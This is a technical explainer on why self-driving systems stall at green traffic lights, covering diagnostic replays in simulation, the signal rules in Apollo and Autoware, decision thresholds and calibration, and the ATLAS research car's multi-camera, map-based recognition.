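The stalls are even harder to interpret because HUGSIM does not track signal colours and AlpaSim maps traffic lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes. A stall in either simulator could be a reasonable response to a red light in the image, or it could result from a false red or inertia. In Odyssey, garage ran the smallest share of red lights but stalled most often, which fits a model that stops more readily whether or not it should. Each model was run only once, which is not enough to establish that pattern.

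Tests on recorded images had revealed little of the red-light problem. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores a model's four-second driving plan from a recorded moment. In moments when the human driver was turning, plans from four of these models passed a set of checks, including one for traffic lights, 86% to 95% of the time. But a driver who is already turning has usually just had a green light, so these moments rarely test whether a model would stop at red.

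### How to tell the causes apart

A researcher who finds an agent standing at a green light in CARLA can replay the same stop, changing one thing at a time. The most direct change is to give the agent the light's true colour, as Zhang and colleagues did for Kyber-E2E. If an end-to-end agent has no separate input for the signal, the researcher has to repaint the lamp a clear, bright green in every frame, leaving the rain, the traffic and the rest of the scene unchanged.

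The next replay restores the original lamp and changes the weather to a clear day. Together, the two results narrow down the cause:

| With the lamp repainted | In clear weather | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives off | Car drives off | The weather hid the lamp or changed its recorded colour |
| Car drives off | Car stays | The agent cannot read this lamp even in good conditions, perhaps because it is small or far away |
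| Car stays | Car drives off | The weather affects something else, for example by producing a false obstacle |
| Car stays | Car stays | Inertia, a real obstacle, or another fault unrelated to the weather and the lamp |

If the car stays stopped in both replays, a third can test for inertia. The researcher keeps the images the same but gives the network a false speed, such as 2 metres per second. If the car then drives off, the zero speed input was keeping it stopped.

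Gao and colleagues used this technique on DrivoR, which often drives straight on where it should turn. They took 110 turns that it had missed and gave it a speed input of 2 metres per second, which was lower than the car's actual speed. DrivoR then turned in 63 of these cases. The experiment tested turning rather than pulling away, but it shows that changing the speed input alone can change a model's driving output. The method is less conclusive for an agent that receives several successive images, because those images also show that the car is not moving.

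Some models write out their reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, writes a sentence before each plan, often mentioning a traffic light or a stop. But Gao and colleagues found that its plans kept the current speed whether the sentence was about stopping or going. So if such a model writes that the light is red while the car is stopped at a green light, that sentence may not be why the car is stopped.

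The replays also need controls. Li and colleagues found that CARLA can produce different sensor data from the same situation, so a car might drive off in a second run even if nothing has changed. The researcher should therefore repeat the original stop several times before changing anything. In their experiments on turns, Gao and colleagues confirmed that a replay with no change reproduced the original drive, and they compared each change with a meaningless one of similar size. For a repainted lamp, the equivalent would be to repaint a similar patch elsewhere in the image.

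The last control is to run the same junction with a red light, because an agent that ignores signals would drive off in every green-light replay and appear to have no fault.

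## Apollo and Autoware, and what a planner does with an uncertain signal

Apollo, led by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, maintained by the non-profit Autoware Foundation, are open-source driving systems, so the rules their planners apply at traffic lights are public. Both let the car go only on green, and neither has a rule that ends a stop if the signal stays unknown. Whether they should have one depends on how sure a car needs to be before it enters a junction.

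### Apollo's recogniser and planner

Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes the recogniser in Apollo 2.0, an early version. The software looks up each signal's position in a detailed map and calculates a box in the camera image where the signal should appear. It uses the telephoto camera if all the signals fit in that camera's view, and the wide-angle camera otherwise. Errors in the map or in the car's estimated position can put the box well away from the real signal, so the software searches a larger area around the box.

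The recogniser then works in three steps:

1. A detector looks for signals in that area. If it finds none, the state is "unknown".
2. A classifier gives each signal four probabilities, for black, red, yellow and green. The most likely colour becomes the state only if its probability is high enough. Otherwise the state is "black".
3. A final step compares the result with earlier readings. It saves each clear red or green and can fall back on the saved colour for a limited time when a new reading is black or unknown. It also changes any yellow that follows a red back to red, until the signal turns green.

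Apollo's documentation gives no figure for the probability in the second step or the time limit in the third.

"Black" therefore covers both an unlit signal and an uncertain reading, so it doesn't give a planner enough information to choose between applying a rule for dead signals and waiting for a better image. *Traffic Lights Architecture*, by TIER IV, an Autoware developer, avoids this confusion by allowing "unknown" as a state the software detects but never as the true state of a signal.

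The yellow rule helps at night, when overexposure can make a red lamp look pale yellow. Under the same rule, if the system misreads a green lamp as yellow after a red phase, the planner receives red. This makes no difference to a stationary car, because yellow would keep it stopped too.

When Apollo reads the signal as red, yellow or unknown, its planner places a virtual obstacle in the lane, 1 metre before the stop line in a typical configuration. The car brakes for it as it would for a parked vehicle, unless stopping would require a deceleration of more than 4 metres per second squared. Only a green reading removes the obstacle.

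### Autoware's recogniser

Autoware has more steps, which Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* sets out for version 2.0.0. A colour can get lost at most of them:

| Step | What it does | How the colour can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Map-based detector | Predicts where each signal should appear | It skips signals that the map labels incorrectly |
| Fine detector | Finds the signal's exact position | It ignores anything that scores below 0.3 |
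| Classifier | Identifies colours and arrows | It returns unknown if the detector found nothing, or if the image is too bright |
| Occlusion predictor | Uses lidar to mark signals hidden behind objects | A lorry or another object hides the signal |
| Camera fusion | Combines the results of several cameras | No camera has a known colour |
| Arbiter | Adds signal states received by radio | The camera reading is more than a second old |

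The fine detector's 0.3 threshold applies to the score for whether an object is a traffic light, not to the light's colour. If no object reaches that threshold, Autoware returns an empty region, and the classifier then labels the colour unknown with a confidence of zero.

The classifier also labels a signal unknown when the brightness of the region exceeds 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold meant for signals with strong light behind them. It therefore labels a green light in front of a low sun unknown instead of giving it the wrong colour. Autoware lists no minimum score for the colour itself.

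When cameras give different readings, Autoware converts each confidence score into log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the reading is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. It adds up the log-odds for each colour and picks the colour with the highest total. In the documentation's example, two cameras give green readings with confidences of 0.95 and 0.94, and a third gives a red reading with 0.95. Autoware picks green, which totals 5.7 (2.9 + 2.8), compared with 2.9 for red. The documentation mentions no minimum total, so Autoware would apparently pick green on a weak reading if no camera gave a reading of another colour.

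The arbiter has an optional safeguard that accepts a colour only when the camera and the radio signal agree. It is off by default. When it is on, Autoware reports a light as unknown if either source is missing, so every light at a junction with no radio transmitter would be unknown, however clearly the camera recorded it.

### What the planners do with each state

| State that reaches the planner | Apollo | Autoware |
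|---|---|---|
| Green | Goes | Goes |
| Red | Stops | Stops |
| Yellow | Stops if it can brake in time | Stops if it is slow, otherwise checks whether it can stop or clear the line |
| Unknown | Stops | Stops |
| No data | Stops | Stops on a real car, goes in simulation |

The last two Autoware entries come from Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner*. ROS Index's *autoware_behavior_velocity_planner package* gives the same rules for version 1.10.0, from September 2026.

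If the recogniser sends nothing, a simulated car drives on where a real one would wait, so testing in simulation can miss this cause of an indefinite stop. A simulated car that receives "unknown", however, stops. According to Autoware's separate page on its traffic light rule, a signal the car has never found counts as permission to pass, which contradicts the table for real cars.

Autoware used to create a stop point only if the light was red, much as CaRINA does, so an unknown state did not stop the car. It now creates one for any state except green or a matching arrow. That change removed the danger of driving through a red light that the recogniser had missed, but it also means the car can stay stopped at a green light that the recogniser fails to read.

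The current rule also requires a stop reading to last for a set time before the car acts on it, so that the car doesn't react to flickering readings. The documentation describes no such delay for setting off, so a single green reading may be enough to release a waiting car. This helps when the recogniser is right only occasionally, but a single false green could also release the car.

### What ends a stop caused by an unknown state

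Neither Apollo nor Autoware limits how long a car may wait. Their time limits apply to traffic light readings and make stopping more likely. When an Autoware reading expires, the planner stops the car whatever the last colour was, and when Apollo's saved colour expires, the state returns to black or unknown.

Another part of Autoware's planner, which checks for vehicles hidden from view at a junction, uses the last known colour of the signal, however old it is. The rule that decides whether to stop uses only the current reading. The distinction makes sense, because entering the junction on an old green is dangerous, while using one as a reason to check for hidden traffic is harmless.

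A car that stops because the light's state is unknown can therefore move again only if it receives new information, such as a readable image or a radio message, or if a person overrides the planner.

Some unknown states come from the map data and will persist after the weather improves. Autoware skips a signal if its map entry has no subtype or has the subtype "solid", so the camera never detects it. autoware_carla_launch's *Run Carla with one Autoware, with traffic light module enabled*, a guide to running Autoware in the CARLA simulator, also lists wrong signal positions in the map as a possible cause of incorrect recognition.

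In a public dataset of Waymo driving recordings, 71.7% of traffic light states were missing or unknown, according to *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025). The figure probably includes many signals that the recording car did not need, so it does not show how often a car lacked a reading for its own lane.

### Apollo at a long yellow light

One early test shows that a planner can keep a car stopped even when recognition is perfect. *ViSTA* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2021) designed 50 test cases for Apollo 5.0 in the SVL simulator and gave Apollo the simulator's true data in place of its own perception.

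In one test, the car started near the stop line and the signal stayed yellow for a very long time. Apollo received the correct colour but did not move. The team recorded this as a failure and wrote that the behaviour was unacceptable under Singapore's rules. They also called the test unrealistic, because no real yellow lasts that long.

The car's behaviour is easy to defend. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a driver may cross the stop line at a yellow light only when it is too late to stop safely, and this exception doesn't apply to a car already stopped at the line. Autoware would also wait, because its rule stops any car below a set speed at a yellow light. The case shows how a planner can contribute to an indefinite stop, since the car needed a green light to proceed, however long it had waited at yellow.

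Some of the ViSTA test cases included bad weather, but it had no effect because Apollo was not using its cameras. The tests therefore provide no evidence about the effects of rain or fog.

### How sure a car should be before it goes

Suppose a car is waiting at a signal and estimates a probability p that the light is green. Let C1 be the penalty for entering the junction on red, and C2 the penalty for waiting at green. Going on green and waiting at red have no penalty.

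If the car goes, it pays C1 only if the light is red, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it waits, it pays C2 only if the light is green, so the expected cost is p × C2. Going is better when:

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to:

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| C1 to C2 | Threshold for going |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
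| 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |

A ratio of 1,000 to 1 could arise if one in a hundred entries on red led to a collision, and a collision was as bad as 100,000 needless waits. These numbers are only illustrative, but the ratio can be high even if most entries on red end harmlessly. The CARLA Leaderboard, by contrast, gives a red-light violation and a scenario timeout the same penalty coefficient, which, taken alone, would put the threshold at 0.5.

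Suppose that fog prevents a recogniser from ever giving green a probability above 0.97. At 1,000 to 1, each decision to wait is correct, because even at 0.97, going has an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000, or 30, while waiting has an expected loss of 0.97. But the car makes the same decision at every image, so it stays stopped indefinitely. A recogniser can therefore cause an indefinite stop without misreading the green light, if it rates green as most likely in every image but never gives it a high enough probability.

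The calculation also shows that green should need a higher probability than red. According to their documentation, Apollo applies the same test to every colour, and Autoware chooses the colour with the most support. A green reading of 0.97 would probably be enough for both systems to go, although the formula would keep the car waiting in this example. They would wait if the detector found no signal or the classifier rejected the image as too bright.

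### Whether a score of 0.97 means 97%

The threshold works only if the recogniser's scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 97% of readings with a score of 0.97 are correct.

Neural networks often give confidence scores that are too high, especially on images unlike those in their training data. If a network was trained on few foggy images, it may give green a score of 0.999 when only 97% of such readings are right. The car would then go, and about 3% of the time it would enter the intersection on red.

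Developers can correct overconfident scores by comparing them with results on images that they did not use for training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two possible colours, a score of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.9. Dividing by 2 gives 3.45, which lowers the probability to 0.97 without changing which colour is most likely.

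Better calibration can therefore leave a car stopped indefinitely where an overconfident recogniser would have let it proceed. The overconfident recogniser was no better at reading the light, and its scores did not reflect the risk of proceeding.

Checking calibration near 0.999 takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reading in a thousand is wrong, a developer needs about 3,000 readings without an error. The readings also have to be independent, so hundreds of images from one wait in fog count as little more than one reading.

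Autoware's better colour classifier for vehicle signals was right on 99.81% of 10,000 test images from Japan, with about 19 errors. If every image were equally difficult, a calibrated classifier would give each one a score of about 0.998, just short of the 0.999 threshold. Most errors probably come from a small number of difficult images, though, and a calibrated classifier would give those lower scores. The published accuracy does not show whether Autoware's classifier is calibrated, and it is not broken down by weather or colour.

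### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold reduces false reds and increases false greens. Suppose that a car meets 1,000 green lights and 1,000 red lights in fog, and that its recogniser is calibrated but never gives green a score above 0.97. The results might look like this, counting each wait at green as 1 and each entry on red as either 1,000 or 10:

| Threshold | Waits at green | Entries on red | Total cost at 1,000 to 1 | Total cost at 10 to 1 |
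|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 25 | 25,400 | 650 |
| 0.80 | 130 | 55 | 55,130 | 680 |
| 0.50 | 39 | 104 | 104,039 | 1,079 |

At 1,000 to 1, the best of these thresholds makes the car wait at every green light. At 10 to 1, a threshold of 0.95 is better. The recogniser is the same in both columns, so the best threshold depends on the ratio. Changing the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. To reduce both errors, the car needs a recogniser that separates the two colours better.

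### Should the threshold fall as the wait grows?

The delay a car has already caused should not affect whether it goes, because that delay is the same whether the car now goes or waits. The planner should instead consider the harm of waiting a little longer. If each extra second does as much harm as the last, a car that has waited for five minutes needs as much evidence that the light is green as one that has waited for five seconds.

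Waiting another second may become more harmful, though, if a queue blocks the junction behind, other drivers start to overtake, or an ambulance arrives. That harm would have to rise about 31-fold for a car to go at a 0.97 probability of green instead of 0.999. Crossing would still be as dangerous as before, and about 30 of every 1,000 cars that set off at 0.97 would enter on red.

A long wait is also weak evidence that the light is green now. Suppose a signal is green for 30 seconds of every 90, and a car has read it as red for five minutes. The signal has turned green several times in that period, so some of the readings must have been wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the recogniser. But without a trustworthy reading, the planner can rely only on the signal being green a third of the time, so p is 0.33. If the car went at that moment, it would probably enter on red.

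The threshold can safely be lower if entering on red is less dangerous. If the car's other sensors show that the junction is empty and nothing is approaching, a collision is less likely. If this cut C1 to a hundredth of its value, the ratio would drop from 1,000:1 to 10:1, and a reading of 0.97 would be enough.

That requires the car to see far down the side road. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared needs five seconds to move 25 metres, about enough to clear a 20-metre junction. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 70 metres. The lidar detector in Kyber-E2E had a range of 32 metres, which fog can shorten. The car would also break the law whenever the light was red.

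A rising cost of delay is a better reason to look for new information sooner than to accept worse information.

### Ways to get better information

Two independent readings can pass the threshold of 1,000 to 1 when neither would alone. If red and green are equally likely beforehand, one reading of 0.97 gives odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of green, and a second independent reading of 0.97 raises them to 1,045 to 1. A second image from the same camera is usually not independent of the first, but an image from a camera elsewhere on the car may be. Autoware adds up the log-odds from its cameras as if they were independent, which overstates the evidence when the same fog affects them all.

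The car can also creep forward, which may move the image of the lamp out from behind a water drop or let the camera see past a pole. Creeping does little in fog. With a visibility of 100 metres, moving from 20 to 19 metres from the lamp raises the share of the lamp's own colour that reaches the camera from 55% to 57%. A car that stops 1 metre before the line also has little room to creep without crossing it. Stopping further back would leave more room, but the car would start with a more distant view.

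Apollo can already creep forward at junctions. *Apollo Planning 规划模块 (2020)*, a blog post about Apollo 5.5, describes how the car stops at the edge of a junction, watches the traffic and then moves forward carefully. Piazzoni and colleagues found that Apollo crept at junctions without signals even when no vehicle was crossing. It creeps to see other traffic, and would need a separate rule to creep for a better view of a traffic light.

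A person can get a stopped car moving when its sensors cannot. With Tesla's driver-assistance feature, for example, the driver can confirm that the car should continue. No confirmation is needed when the car approaches a green light behind a vehicle that is driving through, as long as the car is not in a turning lane and detects the driver's hands on the wheel. A driverless car has to rely on remote staff instead, and they may see only the same washed-out image that the recogniser failed to read.

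### The safety case for treating a missing light as red

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for these arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The developer connects each claim to the evidence for it and lists *defeaters*, reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

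A simple safety case for Autoware's rule could look like this:

- **Claim:** A missed or unreadable signal will not cause the car to enter a junction on red.
- **Argument:** The car enters only when it has a current green reading. If the signal is missing, hidden or unclear, there is no such reading, so the car stops.
- **Evidence:** Tests show that each of these failures reaches the planner as "unknown" or as missing data, and that the planner then stops the car.

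The main attraction of having the car go only on green is that the developer has less to prove. Missing a red light can't make the car run it, so the developer can concentrate on showing that false greens are rare. If the car instead goes unless it sees red, every missed red light is dangerous, and the developer has to show that misses are extremely rare, even in bad weather.

The argument can fail in several ways. The car may take its green reading from a signal for another lane or from an illuminated shop sign. The rule applies only at signals on the map, so a newly installed signal may not trigger it. If a reading disappears when the car is close to the stop line, a sudden stop could cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

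The most important defeater is that a stopped car can be dangerous, contrary to the argument's assumption. A car that stands at a green light for several minutes can block an ambulance or tempt other drivers to overtake dangerously. Bloomfield and colleagues include recovery actions in their template for safety monitors. A rule that only stops the car has no recovery action, so a complete safety case would also need to explain how the car gets moving again.

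How much disruption the rule causes depends on how often readings fail and whether they fail for many cars at once. Suppose each car meets 100 signals a day and one in 10,000 causes an indefinite stop. Each car would get stuck about once every 100 days, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have ten stops a day. If the stops were spread evenly, a small remote team could handle them. But fog affects many cars at the same time, so a large share of the month's stops could happen on the same morning.

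## The ATLAS research car, with several cameras, a map and memory

A car that cannot read a signal can get more information from another camera, a stored map, or its own earlier readings. The German research car CoCar NextGen uses all three. Its traffic light system and the dataset that Polley and colleagues built to train it are both called ATLAS.

### Three cameras, two at a time

The car has three forward-facing cameras, which take images simultaneously 20 times a second. Two copies of one detector run in parallel, so the system processes images from only two of the cameras at a time.

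| Camera | Field of view | Average pixels per degree across | Labelled images in the dataset | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61° × 39° | 31 | 25,158 | Always |
| Telephoto | 31° × 20° | 62 | 5,109 | More than 10 m from the junction |
| Wide-angle | 106° × 92° | 24 | 2,777 | Within 10 m of the junction |

The car relies on its wide-angle camera near the junction because German signals stand close to the stop line. For example, a signal 4 metres ahead of the camera and 3.3 metres above it is at an angle of about 40 degrees. If the cameras point straight ahead, the medium camera's view extends to about 20 degrees above the horizontal and the wide-angle camera's to 46, so a car waiting under such a signal depends on the wide-angle camera alone.

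The wide-angle camera also has the fewest labelled images. Polley and colleagues kept fewer images taken while the car was stopped, to avoid near-copies, unless they showed a rare state such as yellow. Only about 8% of the images show rain. The dataset therefore probably contains few wide-angle images of a green light taken from a stopped car in rain, which is the view that matters most for an indefinite stop.

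Polley and colleagues compared several detectors, first trained on the DriveU dataset alone and then on DriveU and ATLAS together. The table gives the mean average precision of the four that they trained both ways:

| Detector | DriveU training, DriveU test | DriveU training, ATLAS test | Both for training, DriveU test | Both for training, ATLAS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
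| YOLOv9e | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv10x | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The training images mattered more than the choice of detector. The extra images raised scores on the ATLAS test by 0.17 to 0.22, while the four retrained detectors' scores differed by only 0.02.

### Matching detections to the map

The map stores the position of each signal and its arrow, if it has one. It also groups signals that control the same movement, such as turning right, and so always show the same state.

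For each box the detector draws, the software calculates a line from the camera through the centre of the box. It measures how close this line passes to every mapped signal within the next 180 metres. It then pairs boxes with signals so that the total distance is as small as possible, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching. A pair counts only if the line passes within 2 metres of the signal's mapped position.

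Matching all the signals together helps when the car misjudges its own position. Suppose two signals stand 3 metres apart. The left one is green and controls traffic going straight on, while the right one is red and controls right turns. The car is going straight on, but because of a position error it expects both signals 1.8 metres too far to the right:

| | Distance to the left signal's expected position | Distance to the right signal's expected position |
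|---|---|---|
| Green light | 1.8 m | 4.8 m |
| Red light | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |

The Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairing of lights and expected positions with the smallest total distance. The correct pairs add up to 3.6 metres and the swapped pairs to 6.0, so the software assigns the green light to the car's lane. If it instead took the light nearest to each expected position, it would assign the red light to the lane going straight on, and the car would stop at green.

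### From nine detections to one decision

For each mapped signal, the system stores the nine most recent detections from either camera. Each one has a weight:

weight = detector's confidence × (1 − age in seconds/3) × arrow factor

The arrow factor is 1 if the detected arrow matches the map and ½ if it does not. The system adds up the weights for each state and picks the state with the highest total. If a group has several signals, the system uses the most confident result for the whole group.

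The planner then finds the group that controls the car's route. The car goes on green and stops on red or an unknown state. At yellow, the planner calculates whether the car can brake in time.

If both cameras detect the signal in every image, they produce 40 detections a second, so the nine detections in memory cover less than a quarter of a second. Correct detections can outvote a few bad ones, but an error that lasts a second fills the whole memory with bad detections.

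If the detector stops finding the signal, the stored detections lose all their weight within three seconds. The system then has no evidence for any colour, and the rule for unknown states would stop the car.

A short memory lets the car react quickly. The car accepts a new colour after three to five detections, which take 103 milliseconds on average. Processing adds 81 milliseconds, for an average delay of 184 milliseconds. The longest delay was 381 milliseconds, at a hard-to-see signal that was alone in its group and that only the wide-angle camera recorded.

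### What the road tests covered

CoCar NextGen drove itself through Karlsruhe for 230 minutes, and the safety driver never had to brake or accelerate to correct its decisions at traffic lights. The driver would have had to accelerate if the car had stayed stopped at a green light, so this apparently never happened.

The drive is too short to show that such stops are rare. If they happened at random about once every 77 minutes, a 230-minute drive would still have a 5% chance of including none.

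Polley and colleagues labelled every image from the first ten minutes by hand and compared the labels with the system's output. Within 120 metres of the signal, the system was right 99.33% of the time. The errors, at most four seconds in total, came from the short delay after each change of colour. The system made two brief errors at greater distances, when a tree branch and a post partly hid the signal. In both cases the car was turning at a junction where only one signal controlled the turn.

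The 99.33% figure is much higher than the detector's score of 0.72, but the two measure different things. The detector has to find every signal in a single image, however distant, and identify its arrow. The complete system only needs the state of the signal that controls its route, and it has many images of that signal.

The team gives no separate results for rain or darkness, and does not describe the weather during the drive.

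The team also did not test the complete system without its map, its memory or its second camera. Polley and colleagues credit the memory with most of the system's stability. This is plausible because an earlier system without a memory flickered, but no experiment measures the memory's contribution.

The team also recorded signals for an hour from a stationary car. They used the recording only to measure delays, though it could also show whether errors repeat while the car stands still. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes later tests on the same car, 1 to 7 metres from a signal, of patches designed to mislead the detector. Those tests did not involve bad weather.

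### The first mapped traffic lights

Looking for traffic lights at mapped positions became an established idea in 2011, when teams at Stanford University and Google each published a system that did so.

Levinson, Askeland and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the Stanford car, Junior. For each mapped signal, its software works in four steps:

1. It marks the area of the camera image where the signal should appear.
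2. It compares each part of that area with a stored pattern of a traffic light, which gives a score for every possible position.
3. It multiplies these scores into a grid of probabilities from earlier images, then blurs the grid slightly to allow for errors in the expected position.
4. It takes the most likely position and reads the colour from the hue at that point.

With each image, the grid makes the software's estimate of the signal's position more certain. But the last step needs a recognisable hue, which an overexposed lamp does not have.

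Junior's software also treats all the signals for a movement as independent measurements of one state, while ATLAS uses only the reading with the highest confidence. The difference matters if a drop of water corrupts one reading. Suppose the software classifies two signals as green with a confidence of 0.90 each and a third as red with 0.95. ATLAS would report red. If red and green are the only possibilities and the readings are independent, combining them gives green a probability of 0.81.

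*Traffic Light Mapping, Localization, and State Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* explains how the Stanford team made its map. The software tracked each signal through recorded video and calculated its position from the changing viewing angle. Fairfield and Urmson used a similar method at Google, and while the car was driving they searched an area three times the signal's expected size to allow for errors in the map and in the car's position.

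*Vision for Looking at Traffic Lights* (Jensen, Philipsen and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, gives results for both systems. Precision is the share of a system's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of real lights that it reported correctly.

| System | Test conditions | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Noon, dusk and night | 81.5% | 78.0% | 92.9% |
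| Google | Morning, afternoon and night | 99.7% | 61.9% | 93.6% |

Each figure in the survey combines all lighting conditions, so the survey does not show how much worse either system was at night. Levinson and colleagues write that Junior's algorithms work in sun and rain, by day and by night, but they do not give traffic light figures for each condition. A safety driver was always on board.

The Google system was almost always right when it reported a colour, but it missed 38% of the lights. It assumed that an unseen light was yellow, which made these misses safer but caused unnecessary braking. Having several signals for the same lane would also help. If misses were independent, the system would miss both of two signals 14% of the time and all of three about 6% of the time. In fog, or with the sun behind the signals, it would probably miss them together more often.

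### What a map can correct

A map reduces the area the software has to search and, as in Kyber-E2E, removes false detections in places with no signal. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, treat the map as a set of probabilities. A detection gets more weight if it is in a likely position, and the car does not need to know its own location very precisely. According to Jensen and colleagues, the map raised the detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, from 57% to 97%.

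The map also shows which signal controls the car's lane. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a set of recorded drives with maps that link every traffic light to its lanes and mark whether it is for cars, bicycles or pedestrians. A car with such a map would not stop for a red pedestrian signal if it matched each light to the right map entry. Google's map also listed the states each signal could show, so the software could reject any other colour or arrow.

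A detailed map could even help when overexposure turns a lamp white. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* describes a map that stores each signal's three-dimensional shape and the direction it faces. The software could use this information to calculate where the top, middle and bottom lamps should appear in the image. A white spot in the bottom position would then indicate green, even at night, when the housing is too dark to see.

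This requires precise knowledge of the camera's angle. If the lamps are 30 centimetres apart and 20 metres away, the angle between them is 0.86 degrees. An error of more than half that, or 0.43 degrees, would place the white spot nearer to the wrong lamp. At 5 metres, the car could tolerate an error of up to 1.7 degrees. ATLAS's matching is too loose for this method because it accepts a light up to 2 metres from its mapped position.

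Checking a lamp's position against the map does not help detect a sun phantom, in which low sun makes an unlit red lamp appear lit. The lamp is in the expected place, so the false red would seem correct.

ATLAS's map, like Kyber-E2E's, cannot show which lamp is lit now, so it cannot correct the error when the car finds the right signal but reports the wrong colour. A map may store how long each phase usually lasts, but most signals do not run on a timetable that a car could follow to the second.

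### Errors in the map and in the car's position

Relying on a map adds a new cause of indefinite stops. Jensen and colleagues warn that a car may miss a signal that is not on its map, for example at roadworks, and that keeping maps current is expensive. Under ATLAS's published rules, different map errors would have different effects:

| Error | What the system would do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
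| The map lacks a new signal | Discards the detection, because it matches no entry | The car may run a red light |
| The map still shows a signal that no longer exists | Finds no matching detection, so the state stays unknown | Indefinite stop |
| A signal has moved by more than 2 m | Discards the detection, so the state stays unknown | Indefinite stop |
| The map links a signal to the wrong lane | Obeys a signal meant for other traffic | Either error |

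These stops could happen in perfect weather, and waiting would not end them. Polley and colleagues did not report a test with an outdated map. A car could detect some of the map errors itself, since a signal that appears clearly in hundreds of images but matches no map entry suggests that the map is wrong.

Errors in the car's position are usually smaller and briefer. Levinson and colleagues reported in 2011 that Junior's typical sideways error was under 10 centimetres. An error in heading matters more for distant signals. A one-degree error shifts the calculated line by about 2 metres at 115 metres, which is enough for ATLAS to reject a correct match. At 20 metres the shift is only 35 centimetres, so this problem normally disappears before the car reaches the stop line.

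Bad weather can make a position error harder to correct. In the earlier example with two signals, the software found the correct pairs because it had detected both lights. If fog hides the green light, the software detects only the red one. That light is 1.2 metres from the left signal's expected position and 1.8 metres from the right's, so the software would probably assign it to the lane going straight on. The mismatched arrow would halve the red light's weight, but the software would still choose red because it had detected no other light. This mistake would require a position error of more than 1.5 metres, half the distance between the signals, which is far larger than Junior's typical error.

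### How much memory can add

If errors are independent, a car can become almost certain of a colour by combining many poor readings. Suppose that each image gives the correct colour with a probability of only 0.6, and that red and green are equally likely beforehand. Each green reading multiplies the odds of green by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each red reading divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters:

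| Green readings minus red readings | Odds of green | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 0.983 |
| 17 | 985 to 1 | 0.99899 |
| 18 | 1,478 to 1 | 0.99932 |

The car therefore needs 18 more green readings than red ones to pass a threshold of 0.999, which is the right level if entering on red is 1,000 times as bad as waiting at green. At a green light, 100 images give an average of 60 green readings and 40 red, a lead of 20. Reaching a lead of 18 takes 90 images on average, or 4.5 seconds at 20 images a second.

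ATLAS's nine detections would be too few for such a poor detector, because the majority, with equal weights, would be right only 73% of the time. The design suits a detector that makes occasional mistakes. If each detection has a 95% chance of being right, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases.

A longer memory can itself cause a long stop at a green light if it doesn't allow for changes in the signal. If the car waits at a red light for a minute and counts every reading, after 1,200 images it has about 720 red readings and 480 green, a difference of 240. When the light changes, the green count has to make up that difference and then gain a lead of 18. This takes another 1,290 images on average, or about 65 seconds, and the green phase may be over by then.

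ATLAS avoids this by discarding old detections. Some systems in the survey by Jensen and colleagues instead use a hidden Markov model, which includes a small probability that the signal has changed since the last image. This limits how much probability the model can assign to the old colour, so new readings can change the estimate sooner.

Smoothing can also make a system miss more lights. One system from the survey accepted a signal only after it appeared in three successive images. This raised precision by 12% but lowered recall by 6%. In fog, a detector may find a lamp only occasionally, so such a rule could discard the few correct readings.

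### When the errors are not independent

The calculation for 18 readings fails if one cause affects every image. Suppose that in one of every 200 waits at a red light, a drop of water bends light from a neighbouring green signal onto the lamp's pixels, and the car classifies every image as green. The chance of getting a thousand green readings at a red light is then still 1 in 200. If red and green are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the light is green can never rise above about 0.995.

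A system that accounts for this will never reach 0.999 and will keep the car stopped at every green light. A system that wrongly treats the images as independent will pass 0.999 after 18 images, and the car will run the red light in that one wait out of 200. If the drop instead adds red light to a green lamp, the second system assigns red a higher probability with each image, and the car stays stopped.

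Tracking follows a light from one image to the next. Jensen and colleagues point out that many tracking methods use the same visual features as the detector, so they tend to fail when the detector does.

A second camera removes much of the problem with drops. If a drop corrupts each lens in one wait out of 200, independently of the other, it corrupts both in one wait out of 40,000. If both cameras detect green, the probability that the light is green could be well above 0.999. The second camera helps less in heavy rain, when both lenses are likely to be wet, and doesn't help when only the wide-angle camera can see the signal.

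A second camera helps much less in fog, because both cameras look through nearly the same air. Low sun also reaches all the forward-facing cameras, and a sun phantom makes the same unlit lamp look lit in each image.

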